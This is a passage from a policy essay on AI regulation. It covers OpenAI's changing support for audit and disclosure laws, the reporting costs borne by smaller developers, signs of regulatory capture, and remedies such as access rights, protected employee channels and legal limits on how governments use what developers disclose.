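OpenAI's position has changed since 2025. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of the non-profit Encode accused it of trying to weaken SB 53's disclosure requirements and of using its legal fight with Elon Musk to intimidate critics. Mint's *OpenAI accused of using intimidation tactics* reports that another critic, Tyler Johnston, received a demand for documents that he said amounted to a list of everyone his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's Jason Kwon dismissed Calvin's allegations and questioned Encode's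 funding. Whatever the company intended, employees and officials may be less willing to talk to a watchdog if a developer can later demand the watchdog's messages.

By September 2026, OpenAI supported the compulsory independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It also endorsed two California bills on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had already backed both bills.

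Support from large developers doesn't show that a rule is bad, since a company like OpenAI may simply be more willing to accept a burden that its competitors also bear. But the same cost weighs more on a smaller company. A reporting system that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 10% at one that earns $50 million. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its main requirements start at $500 million of annual revenue, where the same system would cost 1% of revenue. The EU's threshold depends on computing power, so a young company with a large model and few customers could face a heavier burden, although the Code of Practice allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply.

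Legislators could look for signs of regulatory capture in the conditions companies attach to their support. A company that supports audits but insists on choosing the auditor, or supports federal reporting only if it replaces stricter state laws, may be trying to weaken its own obligations. Asking smaller developers and outside researchers to comment on draft reporting forms would make such demands easier to notice.

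### Who could change the balance

| Remedy | Whom it would strengthen | Who could grant it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Regulators and evaluators | Legislatures, or states by treaty | They may not know what to ask for |
| Independent funding | Regulators and evaluators | Legislatures or donors | Whoever controls the money gains influence |
| Protected channels | Employees | Legislatures and employers | Retaliation is hard to prove |
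| Promises on use | Developers and states that disclose | Legislatures, or states by treaty | A later government may break them |

A legal right of access would probably help evaluators most, because they could invoke it when a developer refused. Better funding would give them more staff, but not access. Access is also of limited use without expertise, so a government would need to pay for both. Anthropic says money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources, though government money could expose them to the kind of political pressure that CAISI has faced.

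Companies could protect conversations between their staff and evaluators without a new law. Alder could sign a contract that lists the topics employees may discuss with a named evaluator and waives Alder's right to punish them for honest answers on those topics. It could still forbid them to reveal model architectures. An employee could show the contract to a court, which makes it better evidence of Alder's intentions than a statement that the company values open debate.

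Promises about how the government will use shared information need more than an official's word. In 2002, Congress wrote such a promise into law to encourage companies to send the federal government information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The law exempts what they submit voluntarily from public records requests, and bars its direct use in civil lawsuits if they submitted it in good faith. It doesn't protect the same facts if someone obtains them independently, so a company can't hide evidence by reporting it. Congress could adapt this model to reports of AI near misses and unreleased capabilities, with an exception for false reports. The White House's task force could offer something similar sooner, but its promise would not bind the next Congress or California's attorney general.
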